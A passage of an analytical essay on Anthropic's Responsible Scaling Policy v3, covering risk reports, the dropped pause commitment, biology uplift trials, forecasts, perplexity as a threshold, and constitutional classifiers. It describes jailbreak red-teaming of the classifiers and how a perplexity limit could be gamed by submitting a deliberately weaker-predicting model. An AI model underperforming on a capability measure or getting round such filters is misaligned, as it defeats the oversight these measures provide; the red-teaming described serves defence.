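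At least 200 employees must receive the final report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Until July, all regular-clearance staff were supposed to get the complete report, but Anthropic said some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Two hundred readers is still a lot, and many of them will know from their own work whether a description of a safeguard is accurate. They can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously.

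Outside reviewers may come too late to influence the decision. When the policy requires an external review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days. In ordinary cases the executives have approved the report by then. Anthropic says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report. Since April, the trust has also been able to request an external review, and it must approve the reviewers.

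### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Roadmap is mainly meant to force work on its goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, most of which have target dates. All full-time employees, the board and the trust can read the complete version, and the public can read a redacted one. Anthropic says that many of the goals require departments to coordinate and that announcing them should help. In October 2026, for example, one goal was to have a system by January 2027 that could investigate, with little or no human involvement, some cyberattacks carried out with Anthropic's models.

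Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a dated public log of the goals the company has met, changed or dropped. It preserves the earlier wording, target dates and stated confidence, so readers can compare each result with the original promise. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it could outdo its bug bounty participants, and was highly confident of finishing an internal report on how long to keep customers' data. These are rough forecasts, but nobody can give them a Brier score without numerical probabilities. Anthropic also judges the results itself, and in October it decided that it had met the bug bounty goal because its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

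Anthropic may change its goals, but it promises to try not to make them less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. This rule has not changed since version 3.0 of the policy. It can be hard to tell whether the company is following it. On 5 May 2026, ten days before a deadline, Anthropic postponed the first phase of a project on extreme security until the end of September. It said it was moving resources to a broader set of security improvements that would do more good. The policy allows this reason, but a team about to miss its deadline could have given the same one.

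Some goals do require deliberation. Anthropic promised to decide, within six weeks of finishing the report on customers' data, whether to set a further goal, and to announce its decision. A company can keep such a promise by deciding to do nothing, as long as it has considered the question.

### Can good documents come from weak rules?

Karnofsky concedes that the policy's text doesn't require Risk Reports or Roadmaps to be good. A company could comply by publishing a vague report twice a year and a list of easy goals. He replies that outsiders can compare the documents themselves. He used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies. Now he expects committed staff at some companies to do good work in the spirit of a policy, and other companies to feel pressure to match the publicly visible parts. The strength of that pressure will depend on how worried people are about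 AI.

This reply is more convincing about the work a framework forces than about the deliberation. Outsiders can notice a missed date, and some can try to break a filter, but they cannot easily tell how much disagreement went into a risk assessment. A competitor could copy the length and structure of Anthropic's reports without letting anyone challenge a launch.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They were critical at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment, but became more positive after studying the policy. They write that no other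 leading company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They suggest that Anthropic could also commit to minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

Karnofsky says that if a company missed a target, it would be embarrassed, its leaders would be annoyed, and performance reviews would reflect the miss. He admits this is a weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop training models, but thinks specific, realistic goals may make up for it, though he calls this an open question. He compares it to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record.

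Those consequences all concern work. No rule guarantees that a Risk Report will affect anything, even if it concludes that a model is very dangerous. Williams and Freund expect that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would attract much less attention than a pause. Removing the automatic penalty may therefore make honest reports both easier to write and easier to ignore. A company can still hold back voluntarily. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, nine months after dropping the pause commitment, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause alone does not show whether Anthropic's Risk Reports had any influence.

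The argument also depends on having staff who already care about safety. Someone has to object to the exemption, ask how the next report will explain it, and take the matter to a senior manager who will listen. Karnofsky agrees that frameworks get most of their effect from such people. But the same people might have built similar safeguards without a framework, so it is hard to tell how much the framework itself contributes. Karnofsky answers that at Anthropic, individual concern was not enough to coordinate so many departments. This is plausible, but it rests on his judgment of what would have happened without the framework.

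Some critics want a framework that would improve a company's behaviour even if nobody there valued safety. Karnofsky thinks this was never a realistic goal. He argues that nobody understands the risks well enough to write the detailed rules this would need without requiring a lot of useless or harmful work, and that an indifferent company would probably abandon a strict commitment once it became expensive. He sees more hope in outside pressure, which could lead indifferent executives to hire people who take the risks seriously, provided that the pressure depends on what companies do as well as what they write in their policies.

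## The case that only binding limits count

Version 3.0 of the RSP did not require Anthropic's executives to act on a Risk Report. A commenter on Karnofsky's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the executives could conclude that a model's risks outweighed its benefits and release it anyway.

People who want binding limits think the main problem with relying on deliberation is that a company free to decide each case on its merits will usually find reasons to release a finished model, because it has a lot of money at stake and many clever employees. A limit is useful because it still applies when someone has a persuasive argument for crossing it.

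Another commenter argued that the pressure Karnofsky reported feeling when he assessed models is a reason to doubt that Anthropic can govern itself, and that the company had responded by committing itself to even less. It still had a commercial reason to release dangerous models. Karnofsky answered that people often feel pressure not to admit they were wrong, and that this doesn't mean their institutions have failed. That is fair to him and his colleagues, but such pressure is also why we don't usually let people judge their own conduct.

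Publishing warnings and then ignoring them may even do harm. Leicht argues in *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy* that when companies release models despite worrying test results, people get used to ignoring them. If no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can dismiss the next warning as another false alarm. Leicht wants testing to lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from no release to unrestricted release, so that people can later check whether a warning was a false alarm. A company that acknowledged high risk in a Risk Report while defending a launch could weaken later warnings in the same way.

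### Was the policy a promise?

Whether Anthropic broke a promise in 2026 affects how far people should rely on its next one. Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where this discussion took place. He replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them. Habryka had been asking the employees about an informal promise not to advance AI capabilities, which he thought Anthropic had broken. He says they contrasted that vague understanding with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold them to.

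Most of these conversations were private, but Habryka also cited a public one. A critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear. In 2026 Hubinger explained that he had only been describing what the text required, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change it. Habryka compared this to telling a worried user that a website's privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changing the policy a week later and sharing them.

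Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in these complaints, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who relied on it. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Habryka says Karnofsky's own statements about the policy had been consistent.

The policy's text offers some support for each side. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But the policy also had an escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund trace. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 clause was much broader, and said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's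 thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

The RSP was a promise with an exception, and by Habryka's account some employees left out the exception. A careful reader in 2024 could have expected Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor raced ahead. That reader had much less reason to expect Anthropic to drop the pause commitment without invoking the exception, even though the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

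Some people may have planned around the promise. Habryka recalls arguing with people who wanted the United States to beat China to powerful AI. When he said that China would steal the models, they replied that Anthropic had committed to protecting its weights from state hackers, so such protection must be possible. He had long told employees that it wasn't, and that the company would change the standard before it had to meet it. This is an argument against making promises one can't keep, as well as against breaking them.

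Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to break the old rule, and he doesn't think the company should pause just because it once said it would. He still thinks it should lose trust, because people relied on what it said. In his view, Anthropic should now describe its plans as intentions, and outsiders must decide how far they trust its leaders to choose well.

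### What gives a promise its force

A promise changes what a company does only if breaking it has consequences. Suppose a company would gain G by releasing a model early, and would lose K in fines, trust and staff by breaking a promise to wait. A purely self-interested company keeps the promise when K is greater than G. G grows as models become more valuable, so the company may keep its promise for one launch and break it for a later, more dangerous one. If the company can rewrite the promise with few consequences, K is close to zero and the promise has almost no effect.

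Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role In Their Own Governance* (2024) that companies would easily discard responsible scaling policies (RSPs) once the policies became inconvenient. Staying at the frontier takes enormous amounts of computing power, and the investors and technology companies that pay for it expect profits, so they would be unlikely to spend billions on a model that its developer might refuse to release. Hermle and Leicht cite the OpenAI board's attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, when Microsoft almost took most of the company's staff and computing power within hours. They add that nobody outside a company could enforce its RSP, and that Meta, which had not published one at the time, did not seem to have suffered for it.

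The article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents Anthropic's 2026 revision as the outcome Hermle and Leicht had predicted. It quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The prediction was right about the pause commitment, but "easily" is too strong, because the change took about a year and the company kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards. State penalties have since raised K a little, though a company can still avoid them by changing its framework before it would otherwise break it.

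Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 is harder to reconcile with this argument, because the company had already given up its promise to pause. Mowshowitz had said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. In early December it was still too soon to tell whether the pause met those conditions, but it suggests that a company free to decide will not always find reasons to release.

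### Promises between competitors

Even a promise that a company is certain to keep may not help if its competitors carry on. Suppose two companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each would rather race than pause whatever the other does, but both prefer a joint pause to a joint race. If the first company promises to pause no matter what, the second still does best by racing. But if the first promises to pause only if the second does, the second must choose between a joint pause and a joint race, and it prefers the pause.

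*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes this general point about conditional commitments and adds that they are usually much harder to construct than unconditional ones. In one such commitment, US states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same promise.

Anthropic's new policy depends partly on what its competitors do. Williams and Freund explain that the company's default used to be strong future safeguards, which it might weaken if competitors did not match them. The default is now weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Karnofsky regards the commitments about competitors mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions. Anthropic often cannot tell how good another company's safeguards are, so it would not always know whether competitors had met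 the condition.

He also doubts that the industry is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. If such a company would rather race than have everyone stop, a conditional promise will not persuade it to stop.

One LessWrong commenter compared the old RSP to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after a nuclear attack may do no good, but a credible threat to retaliate can prevent the attack. The commenter argued that Anthropic should likewise have kept its promise even when pausing looked pointless, because the promise was meant to prevent a race. The comparison is imperfect because retaliation hurts the attacker, whereas a unilateral pause would probably help a competitor. To influence competitors, Anthropic would have needed to offer them something in return for pausing too.

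### How severe consequences distort an assessment

Karnofsky's main reply is that a severe penalty also affects the judgment that triggers it. A toy model with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if everyone is honest.

Assessors believe there is a probability p that a model has crossed a threshold. If the company declares a crossing and is wrong, it loses C, for example from an unnecessary pause. If it misses a real crossing, it loses L. Declaring therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and not declaring has an expected cost of p × L. The company does better by declaring when:

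p > C / (C + L)

With L fixed at 10, the bar rises with the cost of a false alarm:

| Cost of a false alarm (C) | Probability needed to declare a crossing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 30 | 75% |

If the assessors think a crossing is 40% likely, the company declares it when C is 1 and stays silent when C is 30. The evidence is the same in both cases, and nobody has lied. The pressure might also lead the assessors to lower their estimate of p, which is closer to what Karnofsky worried about.

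The model matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for biology. Anthropic was cautious there, when the required safeguards were manageable, and Karnofsky felt the strongest pressure over later thresholds, where complying would have meant pausing. Both cases fit the model, but two cases are not much evidence.

The formula makes strict rules look better than they are, because it assumes that a correct declaration costs the company nothing, when a pause is expensive whether or not it was necessary. If declaring costs C in either case, the company declares only when p is greater than C / L. With C at 30 and L at 10, it would not declare even if it were certain that the model had crossed the threshold.

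Raising L is another remedy. L is what the company itself would lose by missing a real crossing, which could be far less than the harm to the public. A government could raise it through fines or liability. In the original formula, raising L to 300 while C stays at 30 brings the bar back down to 9%. Anthropic instead lowered C by removing the pause commitment.

### Independent assessors and common rules

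The toy model also assumes that the company decides whether to declare a crossing, even though it would lose C by pausing. An outside assessor would not lose C. Caputo (2024) argues in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that AI companies' public-interest teams will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. But an assessor that lost nothing from false alarms and was blamed for missed dangers would have a reason to declare every model dangerous, so it would need some incentive to be accurate. Karnofsky adds that it is hard to find reviewers with no connections to Anthropic, and that the company would have little recourse if they were unreasonable, because it could not argue in public about confidential details.

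Rules that applied to every company could lower C without removing the consequences, because a company that paused would lose less ground to competitors held to the same standard. If such rules cut C from 30 to 5, the bar would fall from 75% to 33%. An early advocate of these policies argued in *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that the policies make a pause more likely if safeguards aren't ready in time, but that voluntary adoption is no substitute for regulation.

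Karnofsky agrees that safety cannot be left to the companies. He disagrees with Habryka partly about politics. Habryka thinks the effort spent on if-then commitments should have gone into measures that slow AI development directly, such as liability for harm and moratoriums on new data centres. Karnofsky has seen even less political support for slowing AI immediately than for rules based on tests and safeguards.

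A common rule can still leave the key judgment to each company. Under the EU Code of Practice, signatories may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but each signatory decides for itself whether they are. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a US federal framework that would build on state laws, including California's and New York's, and then override them. It would also strengthen the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If the federal law also let companies choose their own thresholds, it would hold every developer to a limit, but the limits could differ between companies.

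### Which commitments were worth keeping?

Williams and Freund take a position between Karnofsky and his critics. They think Anthropic had three options once it expected to miss its old standards. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures, which they consider the best of the three.

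They can therefore accept the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would honour it. They also stress that the company did not weaken any existing safeguard, and that it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was similar.

Williams and Freund are more worried about what will happen without the commitment. Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and governments lose the warning they would have had from a pause. Other companies may cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises, without publishing anything like its Risk Reports. Some people no longer trust Anthropic's promises, and Williams and Freund think it can regain that trust only by following the new policy.

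The revision also removed an earlier checkpoint. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one, and the company no longer commits to making an affirmative case.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more. They suggest commitments to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, to board approval for the most capable models, and to working with new external review organisations, which would encourage people to set them up. They add that if the company thinks only collective action can solve the problem, it should also push harder for regulation.

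These promises would largely avoid the problem in the toy model. Anthropic could meet a minimum staffing level whatever its assessors concluded about a model, so the promise would give them no reason to play down a danger. Board approval would depend on a judgment about the model's abilities, but asking the board is far less of a burden than pausing, so there would be much less pressure to distort that judgment.

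## Have the frameworks' predictions held up?

Anthropic's biology threshold has the longest record of any if-then commitment, so it offers the best evidence on whether danger began where the company expected, whether tests detected it, and whether the safeguards were adequate and ready in time. The prediction that tests would detect the danger held up worst.

### Test results on both sides of the line

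When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background develop weapons. In the test closest to that question, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

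Anthropic reported in its February 2026 Risk Report that participants scored 63% on average with Claude Opus 4 and 25% without it. The ratio, 2.53, was below the company's threshold of 2.8. But the 63% had a margin of 13 percentage points, so even if the 25% were exact, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, either below or above the threshold. All the participants also made critical errors.

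Other test results suggested danger. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, scored 0.91 on a set of virology tasks with a threshold of 0.8. On multiple-choice virology questions with images, it scored 48%, compared with 22% for human experts.

Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about the real risk, for reasons that would remain even if a future model got full marks on all the tests. It did not know how skilled an attacker would be. Experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill usually gained through laboratory work. The company also had to test its models on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

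Tests of automated research have had similar problems. METR reviewed that part of the February report and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. By August, the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

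### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic supported a wet-lab trial, in which people carry out real laboratory work, and hoped it would settle the biology question. Anthropic did not name the trial, but it was probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, and the paper's acknowledgements list four Anthropic employees who helped with the design and operations.

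The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Participants worked alone in a laboratory near Boston for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received no instructions for the experiments and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

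Three core tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed each sample without knowing which group it came from.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI seemed to help more with individual steps. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

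The trial was much less decisive than its size suggests because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, though it does count against the idea that a mid-2025 model could make most novices competent.

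Participants with AI considered it less helpful in the eighth week of the trial than in the second, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Why the result aged so quickly

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended. Participants could use OpenAI's GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of that work, and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. One of the researchers, writing for METR, counted four frontier model launches during the trial. The study took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, whereas companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

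The delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If the trial had shown that AI greatly helped novices, that would still have been alarming in February, since newer models are rarely worse at biology. But a finding of little or no help applies only to the models tested, so a slow trial cannot show that the newest model is safe.

Later work has made the 2025 result look even less reassuring. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to see where the DNA task went wrong. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials were counted as having requested the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 people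 succeeded.

The meaning of the 12 successes depends on whether the starting point is 56 people or 29. If 56 people had a workable plan, about 21% of them managed the practical work, and a lack of hands-on skill looks like the main obstacle. If only 29 did, the figure could be as high as 41%, and bad advice from the models was part of the obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with poorly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find a larger effect, though confirming this would require running one.

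Novices gain far more from AI when the work is entirely on a computer than when it is in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts this result with the much weaker effect in the laboratory. A company that looked only at the computer tasks would probably overestimate the danger from novices, but it might now underestimate that danger if it relied only on the 2025 laboratory trial.

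Companies still lack a quick substitute for laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection's wet-lab trials were still at an early stage.

The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests are any good. Companies would rely on the quick tests between trials, then tighten their safeguards if the next trial revealed a danger. This would work only if a few months of higher risk are tolerable and the company can reverse the release, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model's weights.

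Anthropic later became more confident about the threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's assessments, reports that Anthropic judged a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, to have likely crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training. By August 2026, Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold definitions in more detail, which makes it harder to compare the later judgments with the original prediction.

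### Were the safeguards adequate and on time?

The prediction about readiness came true for ASL-3. Anthropic had the safeguards in place when it released Claude Opus 4.

It is harder to say whether they were adequate, since the policy did not state how much risk could remain. One gap clearly counts against them, because Anthropic's biology classifiers did not cover its contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reported the scale of the gap in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it rated this risk "very low but not negligible" in February 2026. It revised the rating after finding out, but to no higher than "low".

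A gap in coverage is a kind of failure that even months of trying to get past the classifier would not reveal, because the affected conversations never go through it. Such a gap is not evidence that anyone came close to making a weapon.

Cases in Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 also suggest that a danger threshold written around novices covers only part of the problem. The report covers misuse of the company's models from December 2025 to August 2026. Some of the biological research it describes could lead to better vaccines but could also make a pathogen more dangerous, according to WDBO, a US radio station. Anthropic had aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices because it believed these models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with such work. The cases are evidence of what people attempted but do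 not show that the models made an attack more likely.

Readiness looked much worse at the higher levels. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. In February 2026, nine months after it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic described its higher levels as still "largely undefined", explaining that it had been difficult to specify safeguards for models several generations away. That is a reasonable excuse for leaving out details in 2023, but a company cannot prepare a safeguard on time if it has not decided what the safeguard is.

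Only the need for much stronger security was fairly clear, and the outlook for achieving it was bad. RAND, a US research organisation, has defined security levels for protecting model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic cited this finding when it explained why it might be unable to meet its higher standards alone.

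Anthropic could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards to be easy to meet, but it rejected this because it would undermine the policy's purpose. That was more honest than declaring success against a weak standard, but it meant acknowledging that the company had no realistic plan to have the safeguards ready by the time its models required them.

### How well did experts foresee AI's abilities?

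A company that expects a dangerous ability in 2030 will start work on safeguards too late if the ability arrives in 2027. Past expert forecasts give some idea of how large such errors can be.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people, including 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), before they knew the results of the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the median forecasts with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

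| Group | Success forecast without AI | Success forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Virologists did worst even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between groups were uncertain. The result matters for frameworks because companies often ask subject specialists to decide which test results would indicate danger.

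In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found errors in the opposite direction, with almost everyone expecting too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

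These two records are compatible. People underestimated how fast models would improve at computer-based work and overestimated how much mid-2025 models would help beginners with hands-on work. Models are therefore likely to reach a threshold based on quick tests sooner than a company expects, and they may reach it well before they pose the practical danger it is meant to indicate. Something close to this happened to Anthropic in biology.

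Forecasts of harm should be tracked separately. Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after respondents saw the trial results. When they imagined a future trial in which AI raised novices' success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%, their median rose to 0.7%, roughly double their original estimate.

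Nobody can score the 2028 forecasts yet, and the scores will show very little when they come. If there is no outbreak, forecasts of 0.3% and 0.2% will receive Brier scores of 0.000009 and 0.000004, both very close to a perfect score of zero. Even a forecast of 5% would score only 0.0025. A good record of predicting laboratory results gives some reason to trust a person's views about outbreaks, but those results don't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how well public health agencies would respond.

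### A single number for all models?

Companies struggle to tell when a model has crossed a threshold described in words, so some have looked for one they can measure. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

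Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would do better, with a perplexity of 2.

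A company can calculate perplexity in hours, without recruiting novices or asking biologists to grade plans. If every company used the same text and counted tokens the same way, their numbers would be comparable and they could forecast them. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

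Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for results, such as a program that works. This can make the model much better at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to a perplexity limit could therefore keep making its model more capable this way. The limit is also easier to game than most tests, because the company would want a bad score. It could submit a version of the model that predicts text slightly worse but is just as good at everything else.

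A threshold based on perplexity would make it much easier to tell whether a model had crossed it, but harder to explain why it was set there. Nobody knows which value corresponds to helping a novice make a virus, and there may be no such value, since two models that predict text equally well can differ in their knowledge of biology. Perplexity seems more useful as a signal that a new model needs closer examination than as a limit on its own. Even then, companies would need another signal for models improved mainly through reinforcement learning.

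### Did the failed predictions make the framework useless?

Some of the predictions have clear outcomes, but those that matter most for safety are often the hardest to score.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Tests will show when a model crosses Anthropic's biology threshold | Failed for Claude Opus 4 |
| ASL-3 safeguards will be ready when Anthropic needs them | Came true in May 2025, with a gap in coverage |
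| Anthropic will define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Higher levels still largely undefined in February 2026 |
| 27% of novices with AI will complete the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% did |
| The best FrontierMath score will be 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| There is a 0.2% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 | Not yet known, and one year will reveal little |
| ASL-3 safeguards will keep the remaining risk acceptable | Too vague, because the policy set no limit on risk |
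| Serious danger begins when a model can "significantly help" novices | Too vague, because nobody defined how much help is significant |

Anthropic failed to detect the biology threshold, but the rule still had some use because the company applied the safeguards once it could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. Used this way, the rule depends on an easier prediction, that tests can identify models clearly too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic's tests could do this until Claude Opus 4, about twenty months after the company published the policy.

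If Claude Opus 4 was no real help to a novice, Anthropic put a lot of effort into guarding against a threat that had not yet arrived, and its filters blocked some harmless questions from scientists for little benefit. The METR post argues that starting early is still worthwhile, because engineers need months to build a classifier and can use customers' complaints to make it more accurate. To start early, a company needs only a rough forecast of when the danger will come.

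The ambiguity did more damage to the rule's value as a warning, because the evidence justified precaution at one company but was too weak to persuade others to act.

Precaution also depends on having a safeguard to apply. With ASL-3, Anthropic could respond to an unclear result by switching on protections it had already built. It had nothing comparable for the higher levels, so an equally unclear result there would have meant either pausing or changing the policy.

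## Did thresholds change engineering work at Anthropic?

The ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic had ready in May 2025 count in favour of the RSP only if the company would not have built them anyway, and it had other reasons to do so. A weapons scandal could cost it customers, and many of its employees worry about misuse. Four questions help to separate the policy's effect from these other reasons:

- Did the rule come before the work?
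- Did the people who did the work cite the rule?
- Did the change cost the company something?
- Did similar companies without the rule do the same?

A rule cannot have caused work that engineers finished before the rule existed. Citations of the rule while the work is under way are better evidence of its influence than praise afterwards. Cost matters because companies make cheap improvements whether or not a rule requires them. Comparing Anthropic with other companies comes closest to an experiment, but it is also the hardest test to apply because most leading AI developers now have their own frameworks.

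Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wrote the rule, did the work and published the results. Outsiders attacked the filters in several tests, so they could have exposed a very weak filter. But they cannot see how the company divided its engineers' time, or what its managers would have done without the policy.

### The filters against weapons requests

Anthropic published its first ASL-3 requirements in September 2023, well before its researchers described their new classifiers in January 2025. The company activated the safeguards four months later. In a footnote, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the work to the company's RSP commitments. Karnofsky later gave much the same explanation, but the footnote is stronger evidence because it came before Anthropic had declared the safeguards a success.

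To build a filter, the researchers write a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution. For example, high-school chemistry is permitted but purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model then writes example conversations about each subject, and the researchers add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. They use this material to train two classifiers, one to read users' requests and one to read the model's answers. The second gives a new score after every token, so it can cut off an answer halfway through.

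In the first large test of the prototype classifiers, 405 invited participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to extract answers to ten dangerous questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused many more requests than later versions did. A more practical version stopped over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

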